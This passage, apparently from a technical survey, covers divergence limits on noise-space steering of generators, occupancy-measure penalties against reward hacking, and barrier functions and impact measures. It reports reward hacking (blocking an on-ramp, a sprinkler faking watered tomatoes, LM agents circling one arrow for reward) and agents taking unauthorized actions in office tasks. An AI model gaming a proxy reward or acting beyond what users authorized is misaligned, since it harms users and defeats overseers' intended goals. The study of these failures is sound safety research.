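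ZeNO usually works well as a search method. It raised the average PickScore of SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, from 21.65 to 23.43, while choosing the best of the same number of ordinary pictures (best-of-N) raised it to 23.08. ZeNO did worse than best-of-N at placing objects in the requested positions (68% correct, against 90%), which the researchers attribute to ZeNO's dependence on the starting noise.

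### When squared distance stands in for KL

A trained network can replace the search by moving each draw z to z + D(z) in one step. Calculating the KL of the resulting noise requires D to be smooth and the move to be invertible, so that no two draws end up at the same point. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of D. Near z, the move multiplies volumes by |det(I + J)| and divides the density by the same factor. The log-ratio of the new density to the old one at z + D(z) is therefore

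ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(z + D) − ln|det(I + J)| = z·D + ½‖D‖² − ln|det(I + J)|

For Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that z·D has the same average as tr J, the sum of J's diagonal entries. Averaging over z gives

KL = E[½‖D‖² + tr J − ln|det(I + J)|]

Many methods penalize only the first term, half the mean squared distance. That is exact when D is the same for every draw, since J is then zero. In other cases it can be far too high or too low. For a noise vector of 16,384 numbers:

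| Change to the noise | Half the mean squared distance | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector of length 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverse every sign | 32,768 | 0 |
| Shrink every number by 10% | 82 | 170 |
| Round every number to the nearest 0.001 | 0.0007 | infinite |

Reversing the signs adds nothing to the KL because the Gaussian is symmetric. Rounding moves the whole vector by only about 0.04, but it puts all the probability on a grid that the original distribution hits with probability zero. Computers already round all numbers, so in practice what matters is whether the new grid is much coarser. The formula doesn't cover rounding, which isn't invertible, but a smooth invertible move can approximate it. If that move squeezed nearly all the noise into bands a hundredth as wide as the gaps between grid points, the KL would be about 4.6 nats per number, or 75,000 in total. This would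 barely change the output of most generators, but a generator with enough gain could turn the squeezed noise into entirely different pictures.

### Learned corrections for fast image generators

The Noise Hypernetworks of Eyring and colleagues penalize the squared length of each correction. They prove that if D has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the two omitted terms together amount to at most

d × [−ln(1 − L) − L]

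where d is the number of noise values. SANA-Sprint, one of their generators, starts from 32,768 values, so the possible error is 1.6 nats for L = 0.01 but 176 nats for L = 0.1. Training starts with no correction at all, where the error is zero, but nothing enforces a limit on L afterwards. The penalty is thus a reasonable estimate of KL for small, smooth corrections, but not a bound.

One experiment rewarded SANA-Sprint for redness, measured as the difference between the red channel and the average of the other two. Fine-tuning the generator directly produced redder pictures but damaged them badly, and the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep the generator from producing solid red within a few steps. The noise network made the pictures redder with little loss on ImageReward, a separate score for how well they matched their prompts.

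They then trained on four preference and prompt-matching scores and tested the result on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions. The noise network raised SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.75, while direct fine-tuning lowered it to 0.67. A separate noise search for each picture reached 0.81, but took 30 seconds instead of 0.3. Direct fine-tuning apparently had no comparable penalty on drift, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of working in noise space from the benefit of the penalty.

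LeNO, the method of Kim and colleagues with a strict upper bound on the noise KL, avoids any condition on smoothness or invertibility. Its network predicts an average correction m(z), adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to it, and applies the sum to z. The program then rescales the result to the original length of z. When m is zero, this procedure leaves the noise distribution exactly Gaussian, because the random step favors no direction and the length is unchanged. The new noise is a fixed function of z and the step, so the data-processing inequality applies to that function too:

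KL(p‖p₀) ≤ E‖m(z)‖²/(2σ²)

With their σ of 0.2, the corrections must have a root-mean-square length of at most 0.2 to guarantee a KL of at most 0.5 nats. The squared-distance approximation would allow a length of 1, so the provable limit is five times stricter. The random step, which has a typical length of 26 for SDXL-Turbo's noise, adds nothing to the KL.

Kim and colleagues trained both methods on SDXL-Turbo, with a separate network for each reward:

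| Method | Generator calls per picture | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 5.339 | 21.932 | 0.761 |
| Noise Hypernetworks | 2 | 5.382 | 21.951 | 0.939 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.460 | 22.715 | 1.019 |
| Best of 800 ordinary pictures | 800 | 5.714 | 22.993 | 1.201 |

They also checked for collapse by comparing pictures made from eight different draws for the same prompt. Over the first 800 training steps, the pictures kept at least 97.7% of their original variety by two measures. LeNO needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so it also works for protein design, where the reward comes from an external folding program. LeNO raised one generator's share of usable protein backbones from 15% to 31%. ZeNO reached 28% but needed 480 reward evaluations per protein.

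### Learning the reweighted noise

The ideal noise distribution for a reward r and a price α has a simple form:

p\*(z) ∝ p₀(z) exp(r(g(z))/α)

where g is the generator. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, prove that noise from p\* gives exactly the reweighted output distribution that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. The weight depends only on the picture, so the relative odds of two vectors that give the same picture stay the same. The extra term in the data-processing inequality is then zero, and the noise KL equals the output KL. Limiting the noise distribution therefore costs nothing in principle compared with limiting the outputs of the frozen generator.

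Their method, NPO, trains a small flow model, which transforms Gaussian noise gradually by following a learned velocity. The penalty is the squared difference between this velocity and that of a reference flow that leaves the noise distribution Gaussian. With the right weight at each moment, this penalty would approximate the KL divergence, but they set all the weights to one. NPO therefore discourages drift but gives no numerical bound on it.

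In a language model that writes text in four steps, NPO raised the average reward from 0.14 to 0.94. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that a text was about a chosen topic. Fluency and word variety stayed close to the base model's. The rise in reward requires an output KL of at least 1.63 nats, so by the data-processing inequality the noise must have drifted by at least that much. A hard cap of 0.5 nats on that drift would have held the average reward to at most about 0.57.

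The researchers compared NPO with Flow-GRPO, which changes the generator's weights and penalizes KL divergence from the frozen version. Flow-GRPO raised the image rewards in four-step generation, but prompt matching and variety fell sharply, and none of its protein backbones was usable. NPO retained much more quality in both cases. But the researchers chose each method's settings by how well and how steadily the target reward rose. This favors weak penalties, so Flow-GRPO might have done better with a stronger one.

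### Steering a robot through its noise

Some robot policies are also generators, which turn the robot's current state and a Gaussian noise vector into a short sequence of actions. DSRL, a method by Wagenmaker and colleagues, freezes such a policy and uses reinforcement learning to train a second one that chooses the noise. Simsir and Oguz (2026) object in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* that the chosen noise replaces the random draws, so it can become very unlike them, and the robot may be left with only one of its ways to do a task. On a simulated running robot, with the noise vector's length loosely capped at 100, DSRL chose longer and longer vectors while performance fell.

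Their own method, LP-DS, keeps the random draw ε and adds a learned change Δ(s, ε), where s is the state. Training maximizes the estimated reward subject to

E‖Δ(s, ε)‖² ≤ δ

and automatically raises the price of large changes whenever the average exceeds δ. By the squared-distance approximation, this caps the average KL at δ/2 nats per decision. It is not a strict bound, for the same reason as with Noise Hypernetworks. The average also allows large changes in a few states. With δ = 0.35, the setting in most of the experiments, the network could leave 99% of states alone and move the noise by a length of 5.9 in the remaining 1%, where the KL would be about 17.5 nats.

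Even small amounts per decision add up over a task. In one test, a point moved through a square for 20 steps and could earn the same reward at any of four goals. If the frozen policy reaches each goal a quarter of the time and the approximation holds in the states visited, the cap limits how often the new policy can reach any one goal:

| δ | KL over 20 steps (nats) | Highest possible share for one goal | Observed behavior |
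|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 46% | Several goals |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 73% | Several goals, more direct paths |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 91% | One dominant goal |

Complete collapse to one goal takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A δ of 0.35 would allow 3.5 nats over the same 20 steps, so it couldn't prevent collapse in this task.

LP-DS still preserved more variety than DSRL in a simulated task with a robotic hand, and performed better on most benchmarks. On a simulated walking robot, it scored about 5,000 points, compared with roughly 4,000 for the best alternative. But DPPO, which retrains the policy's weights, kept the variety of actions closer to the original than either noise method did, so adjusting the noise instead of the weights doesn't by itself preserve variety.

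Simsir and Oguz also trained LP-DS in simulation and then ran it on a physical robot arm. With LP-DS, the arm placed a cube correctly in 33 of 40 attempts, up from 18 with the frozen policy, and hung a mug on a holder in 17 of 20, up from 11.

### Faults and effects that the bound does not cover

The main limitation of any bound on drift, as the frozen policy's 22 failures with the cube show, is that a policy with zero drift would keep failing about as often. LP-DS did better only because it moved away from the original policy.

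The bound also limits how often something happens, regardless of how much damage it does. Suppose someone puts a glass where the frozen policy usually swings the arm. A policy that stays close to the frozen one will knock the glass over about as often, and the KL is the same whether the glass holds water or acid.

Avoiding the glass requires a limit defined in terms of the glass. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, search for noise that produces actions keeping the robot's predicted path clear of obstacles. They also penalize noise vectors of unusual length to keep the actions similar to those the policy learned. This penalty doesn't bound the KL divergence or take the obstacles into account. Checking the predicted path protects against collisions, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the program predicts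 where the robot's actions will lead.

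## Limits on actions compared with limits on the states reached

When an agent acts over many steps, the control variable is the action it chooses at each step, and the outcome is the states it reaches. Engineers can penalize a policy for acting differently from the base policy or for ending up in different states. The usual KL penalty compares actions. Comparing states takes more work, but small differences in action can lead to very different states.

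### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the long-run distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The standard definition gives step t a weight of γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function R.

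Suppose that a cleaning robot works on a landing at the top of a staircase and cannot climb back up if it falls. At each step the base policy drives over the edge with probability 0.001, and a new policy does so with probability 0.01. If p is this probability, the robot's share of time on the landing is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99:

| | Base policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of driving over the edge at each step | 0.1% | 1% |
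| Share of time on the landing | 91% | 50% |
| Share of time at the bottom of the stairs | 9% | 50% |

At any single step on the landing, the two policies' action distributions have a total variation distance of 0.009 and a KL divergence of 0.014 nats. Their state distributions differ much more, with a total variation distance of 0.41, a KL divergence of 0.55 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 2.0.

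### Slightly too little insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy monitors a patient's glucose level and chooses insulin doses. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of the insulin. In their example, a policy trained on the proxy kept its distribution of doses close to the base policy's and was only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

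A small shortfall in one dose does little harm, but the policy repeats it, and the effects build up. A penalty on changes to the dose distribution measures only the small shortfall. A cap on dose size would not help, because the harm comes from doses that are too small. The damage is clear in the distribution of glucose levels, which is part of the occupancy measure.

### What a limit on occupancy guarantees

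The definition of a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues leads to a guarantee. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy and μ₀ the base policy's occupancy measure. With all means and standard deviations (σ) computed under μ₀, the correlation between the two rewards is

ρ = E[(R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ_R]

For positive ρ, their theorem covers any policy that never enters a state, or takes an action there, that has zero probability under the base policy:

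Δtrue ≥ [Δproxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]/ρ

Here Δtrue and Δproxy are the increases in average true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in units of its own standard deviation. The last term is the most the proxy could have risen because of its errors alone. It contains the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's.

If ρ is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the same rise in the proxy guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 0.375 standard deviations.

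The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, call them Z̃ and Z, and let e = Z̃ − ρZ be the proxy's error. Under the base policy e has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². Its mean under the new policy μ is therefore

Σ (μ − μ₀) e = Σ [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀] × [√μ₀ e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the two brackets' lengths, which are √χ² for the first and √(1 − ρ²) for the second. So Δproxy − ρΔtrue is at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²), which rearranges to the theorem.

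The right-hand side of the theorem is zero for the base policy. Its value for a policy that maximizes it is therefore at least zero, so that policy's true reward can't be lower than the base policy's. This rules out reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense but doesn't guarantee improvement. The proxy can rise by at most √χ², so with ρ = 0.3 the bound is positive only if the proxy rises by at least 95% of the maximum possible at that divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy would raise both rewards but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

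For a small shift of size δ away from the base policy, the proxy reward rises in proportion to δ, while KL and χ² rise in proportion to δ². With either as the penalty, a small enough hack therefore still gains more proxy reward than the penalty takes away, whatever the penalty's fixed weight. The square root of χ² rises in proportion to δ, so with a large enough weight, the penalty exceeds the gain from even the smallest hack.

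### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

A second theorem covers penalties on the average divergence between a policy's actions and the base policy's, for almost any measure of divergence and any increasing function of it. For each such penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy where some policy has a higher proxy reward than the base policy even after subtracting the penalty, but gets less true reward.

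The construction resembles the staircase. An agent starts in a good state and eventually moves to a bad one, where it stays. The proxy ranks these two states in the wrong order but scores two other states, which the agent can't influence, correctly, so the overall correlation is positive. With γ = 0.999 and ρ = 0.5, if the new policy doubles the chance of leaving the good state from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, the bad state's share of the time spent in the first two states rises from a half to two thirds. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. The average action KL is only 0.00003 nats, so the coefficient on the action penalty would have to exceed 2,500 per nat to cancel the proxy's gain. The occupancy penalty, at the strength set by the theorem, is 0.144, which is more than the gain.

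The order of the choices matters here. The proof starts from a fixed penalty and then picks an environment in which small changes have enough time to add up. Someone who knows the environment can do better, because a limit on actions does limit occupancy once γ is known. By the chain rule and the data-processing inequality,

KL(μ‖μ₀) ≤ (average action KL)/(1 − γ)

The cleaning robot's average action KL is 0.0071 nats, since it makes no choices at the bottom of the stairs. The bound on its occupancy KL, which counts both states and actions, is 0.71 nats, and the true value is 0.56. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, proves a related lemma that turns a cap on the average KL per token into a bound on the shift in occupancy. Because 1/(1 − γ) is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, a useful limit on states may require an extremely tight limit on actions.

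### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, including the traffic simulator described earlier, where the hacking policy raises the average speed by parking a car on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic flows freely. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The gridworld has a robot that waters tomatoes and a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For the chatbot, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with eight billion stands in for the true reward.

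The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
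| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.62 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 7.32 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

(The gridworld figures for occupancy KL come from the paper's full results. Its summary table lists 7.07 and 6.86, which belong to a weaker choice of strength.)

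The glucose results fit the theory best. No strength of action penalty produced a median better than the base policy's, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, the action penalty closed 73% of the gap and the occupancy penalty closed 84%. In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty closed only 21%, probably because a much better policy would have to behave quite differently from the base one.

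Limits on states can also fail. The traffic runs with a KL penalty on states had a good median but a standard deviation of 22.6, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty on actions. One fully hacked run in five would produce about that much variation. In the glucose simulator, the strongest chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −113.3, much worse than the base policy. Errors in estimating the penalty are the likely cause, because an exact penalty of that strength should have kept the policy close to the base policy, where training started.

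Chi-squared did better than KL in most comparisons, though not in the pandemic simulator when the penalty covered only states. For the chatbot, the medians were close, but one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini chose that run's answers over the base model's only 11.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the worst chi-squared run. The penalties used in these runs are about equal for a reply that has become 100 times more likely (0.09 for KL and 0.08 for chi-squared). For a reply that has become 10,000 times more likely, the KL penalty is 0.21 and the chi-squared penalty is 8.0.

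### Estimating the divergence

The additional network that Laidlaw and colleagues train to estimate occupancy divergence is a *discriminator*, which learns to tell whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. If it does this as well as possible, its output is

d(s, a) = ln[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a)]

The program then subtracts an amount proportional to exp(d) from the reward for each step. In the staircase example, a robot at the bottom would have a ratio of 5.5 and one on the landing a ratio of 0.55, so the penalty would be ten times as large at the bottom.

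Every round of training needs fresh runs from both policies and further training of the discriminator. The exponential also makes the method fragile. The researchers capped the penalty term because numerical errors stopped training without a cap, and they left out the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimated χ². Both measures make training more stable but weaken the penalty on unfamiliar states, where χ² is supposed to be strictest.

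Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original discriminator got too few updates per round and underestimated the ratios, so some policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never did. More training greatly reduced those visits and improved the policies' worst-case reward. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator detected no such visits for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

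They also derive the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation, which improves the guarantee to

Δtrue ≥ ρΔproxy − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − Δproxy²)

if the base policy covers every state and action that the new one visits. In the earlier example with χ² = 1, the guaranteed rise goes from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when Δproxy exceeds √((1 − ρ²) χ²), so the new one doesn't certify an improvement for any policy that the old one missed.

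A more practical objection, from Liu and colleagues, is that Laidlaw's team picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The strengths of the action penalties in the table were picked the same way, so the comparison is fair, but all the figures are better than a designer could count on.

### When good behavior is far from the base policy

An occupancy penalty penalizes unfamiliar states whether they are good or bad. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how much this matters in four gridworlds. For each gridworld, they trained a safe but limited policy, a hacking policy and an "oracle" policy that learned from the true reward, then checked whether any penalty strength λ would rank the oracle above the other two.

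Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 5, the oracle earns 8 at a distance of 2 from the safe policy, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a distance of 4. If the penalty is λ per unit of distance, the oracle scores higher than the safe policy only when λ is below 1.5 and higher than the hacking policy only when λ is above 6, so no λ makes the oracle the best of the three.

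When the policies chose actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their estimated value, a suitable λ existed for all ten training runs in one gridworld and for none in the other three. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value, apart from 5% random moves, a suitable λ for the √χ² penalty existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four gridworlds. In the gridworld with 0%, a switch makes the agent receive +10 for delivering rocks, which are really worth −1, while diamonds earn +1.

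The test ranks three fixed policies. Training a policy with the penalty might have produced a compromise better than all three. The results also depend heavily on the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the environment without the opportunity to hack, and it transferred imperfectly. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw's base policy had learned from the true reward and then had 10% random actions mixed in, so it was already close to the best behavior. An occupancy penalty therefore works well for removing the faults of a good policy but poorly for moving from a cautious policy to a very different good one.

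### From a single reply to an agent with tools

The chatbot column of the results has no occupancy figures because the two kinds of penalty are the same for a single reply. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between replies, for both KL and chi-squared.

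Laidlaw and colleagues show that the action KL and the occupancy KL also coincide if every token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce it. The occupancy KL is exactly the discounted sum of the KLs at each token, so the inequality with 1/(1 − γ) becomes an equality.

They expect the two penalties to differ once agents use tools or hold long conversations. How much the penalties differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' outputs, the KL still adds up in the same way, because the tools respond identically to identical commands from either policy. If the state is the contents of a disk, many transcripts lead to the same state. An agent that switches from one command for deleting an old folder to another with the same effect may incur a large action penalty, although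 the disk ends up the same. A KL limit on everything the agent writes still limits the drift in disk states, but it counts harmless rewording as much as a new habit of deleting files.

Even in a single long reply, a limit on each token guarantees little about later states. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured the drift between the policy that generated a batch and the one being updated. The probability ratios for individual tokens stayed fairly stable along the reply, but the ratio for the text so far, which is the product of all earlier token ratios, moved further and further from 1. If every token's ratio were 1.001, the product after 5,000 tokens would be about 148.

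An exact correction would multiply each update by the product of the ratios, but the variance of that product grows exponentially with sequence length. Cai and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the ratios and narrow the permitted range roughly in proportion to 1/√t at token t. On mathematics problems, their method scored up to 48% higher than GRPO, whose KL kept growing until training collapsed. But the geometric mean in the example is still only 1.001, so the method responds to ratios that consistently shift in one direction without measuring how far the states have moved.

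Papers on agents with tools raise the same concern, mostly about training stability. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes how the state grows one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block of outside text between replies, which makes it harder to estimate how good an action was. *RTPO* (2026) argues that clipping each token is not enough to correct drift in long tasks when training data comes from outdated policies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives a bound on how far occupancy can shift within one turn. These papers limit change from a recent policy, so they don't test whether penalizing divergence in occupancy from a fixed base model would prevent reward hacking.

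Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closer to testing an action penalty on agents. They converted gridworlds into text and used GRPO with a KL penalty of strength 0.01 to train models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In one gridworld, a boat is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrows. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden reward, which measures real progress, ended near 0 out of 50.

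The KL penalty did not prevent this, but Çağatan and Zhao tested it at only one strength and did not test an occupancy penalty. Their untrained models also performed near the minimum, so there was no good base policy to stay close to. By Laidlaw's definition this may not be reward hacking, since it is unclear whether the hidden reward fell below its starting point.

### Constraints on named states

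A designer who knows which states are bad can limit them directly. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each state and action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the policy maximizes reward subject to

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

For the insulin policy, the cost could be 1 whenever glucose is below 70 or above 180 milligrams per deciliter and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.05, the patient's glucose may be outside that range for at most 5% of the (discounted) time. Training programs often enforce this limit by increasing the penalty weight on the cost as long as the average cost exceeds d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* adapts TRPO's trust region to these problems.

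This kind of limit needs no base policy and leaves the agent free to reach unfamiliar states that the constraint doesn't penalize. But it limits only an average, so the permitted 5% could consist of slightly high readings or fatally low ones. Both count the same unless the designer weights severe cases more heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. For example, a limit on waiting times would stop the car from blocking the on-ramp, but only if the designer thought to include it.

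### Barrier functions and caps on action size

Some states are bad enough that an agent should never enter them at all. Control engineers handle these with a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set of states, zero at its edge and negative outside. At every step the controller may take only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive or zero, it can never become negative, so the system never leaves the safe set. The value of η determines how fast the system may approach the edge. With η = 0.2, it can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin in one step.

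Take the unstable system from earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + a(t), and let the safe set be all x between −1 and 1, with h(x) = 1 − |x|. For η = 0.2, the condition becomes |1.1x + a| ≤ 0.2 + 0.8|x|, which permits these actions:

| Current x | Lowest permitted action | Highest permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −1.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −1.91 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −2.10 | −0.10 |

A safety filter can apply this constraint to any policy. If the policy outputs an action of 0.05 at x = 0.9, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, −0.07. At x = 0, the filter leaves the same action unchanged.

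At x = 0.9, a limit on states forbids doing nothing, because the system would leave the safe set within two steps. A cap on the size of actions always permits doing nothing, and it can stop the controller from recovering. If no action may exceed 0.05, the controller cannot bring the system back from x = 1, where x grows by 0.1 per step on its own. The designer must then shrink the safe set to values between −0.5 and 0.5, because a push of 0.05 just cancels the growth at the ends of that range.

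The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the true growth factor is 1.2 instead of 1.1, an action of −0.1 at x = 1 leads to 1.1, which is outside the safe set. A designer who knows only that the factor lies between 1 and 1.2 can require the condition to hold for every value in that range, which means pushing x back by at least 0.2 at the edge of the safe set. Delays cause a similar problem. Insulin acts over hours, so the next glucose reading hardly depends on the latest dose, and a useful barrier function has to include the insulin already in the patient's body.

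A cap on actions is enough when disturbances fade at a known rate, as in the earlier stable system. The controller then doesn't have to measure x, so less can go wrong than with a barrier function.

A limit on states requires a way to measure the state, a model of what each action will do, a definition of which states are safe, and at least one acceptable action in every safe state. It protects only what the definition covers, so some researchers penalize changes to the world more generally.

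## Impact measures, which limit effects on the world

An *impact measure* is a formula for how much an agent changes the world. Designers subtract a multiple of it from the agent's reward to try to get the agent to do its task with few other effects. They use this general penalty because nobody can list every effect to avoid. For example, someone who rewards a robot for crossing a room may not think of the vase, cat or power cable in its way. The control variable is still the agent's action, but the outcome is now everything that the action changes. Most impact measures compare the world with what it would be if the agent did nothing, whereas an occupancy penalty needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably.

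### Why fewer or smaller actions are not enough

One press of the Enter key can save a note or send a dismissal letter to 10,000 employees. A limit on the number or size of actions can't permit the first and forbid the second. An agent limited to 100 commands could use one of them to start a script that runs a million more. Tidying a room, on the other hand, takes thousands of movements and usually harms nobody.

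Current agents often cause side effects in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an action the user had not authorized, such as changing the wrong entry or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 12.8% even among runs that achieved the user's goal. It was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous.

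### Distance between two versions of the world

Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article, considers a direct approach, which is to penalize the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of doing nothing:

E‖outcome of policy − outcome of doing nothing‖

The problem is that distance depends on how the program describes the world. Pushing a sofa across a room is a far larger change than erasing a hospital's records if the program adds up the movements of atoms, but no change at all if it counts changed files. Arbital points out that choosing which variables matter requires a value judgment, which low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. The hope is that "few side effects" is still simpler to define or learn than "no bad side effects".

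Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make the choice of variables matter less by using an enormous number of them. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is a bounded score for the task, R is the impact and μ is the strength of the penalty. The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world possible, the start signal passes through a noisy wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Billions of unrelated variables then describe both worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and one version of the impact is

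R = max over cells |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|

The reasoning is that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing many of these variables. The AI estimates how its actions would change the probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables.

As written, this formula can miss an enormous change. Suppose a million cells are equally likely without the AI, and the AI moves all the probability evenly to a million different cells. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001, although the total variation is 1. Using total variation would fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein note that KL divergence would not work, because it is infinite whenever the description records whether the AI is on.

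They also suggest checking whether the AI's presence makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions. This would measure changes in how well the world serves various goals, rather than changes in how it is arranged. The two best-known impact measures also move away from how the world is arranged, but they measure changes in what the agent could still achieve.

### Relative reachability

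A simple rule against irreversible effects would penalize an agent when it can no longer return to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this penalty is already at its maximum after one irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their own measure counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

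d = (1/N) Σₛ max(Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, c is the current state and b is the baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. Reach(x, s) is γᵏ, where k is the fewest steps needed to get from x to s, or zero if s can't be reached from x. Because of the maximum with zero, states that have become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

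Suppose that a robot starts in the top-left cell of a two-by-two grid and has to reach the bottom-right cell. A vase stands in the top-right cell and breaks if the robot enters. The bottom-left cell is empty, so both routes take two moves. There are seven possible states, three with the vase intact and four with it broken. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of each state after the robot's first move is:

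| State to reach | After doing nothing | After entering the vase's cell | After entering the empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, robot at start | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Intact, robot in empty cell | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Intact, robot at goal | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Broken, robot at start | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Broken, robot in vase's cell | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken, robot at goal | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
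| Broken, robot in empty cell | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Entering the vase's cell reduces total reachability by 1 + 0.90 + 0.81 = 2.71, and dividing by seven gives a penalty of 0.39. Entering the empty cell makes five states slightly slower to reach, for a penalty of 0.06. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count, so the penalty is 3/7 = 0.43 for the vase's cell and zero for the empty cell.

The penalty discourages irreversible actions but doesn't forbid them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The agent still makes the omelette if the reward is large enough, but it doesn't break a vase just to shorten its walk slightly.

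### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, which need not have anything to do with its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

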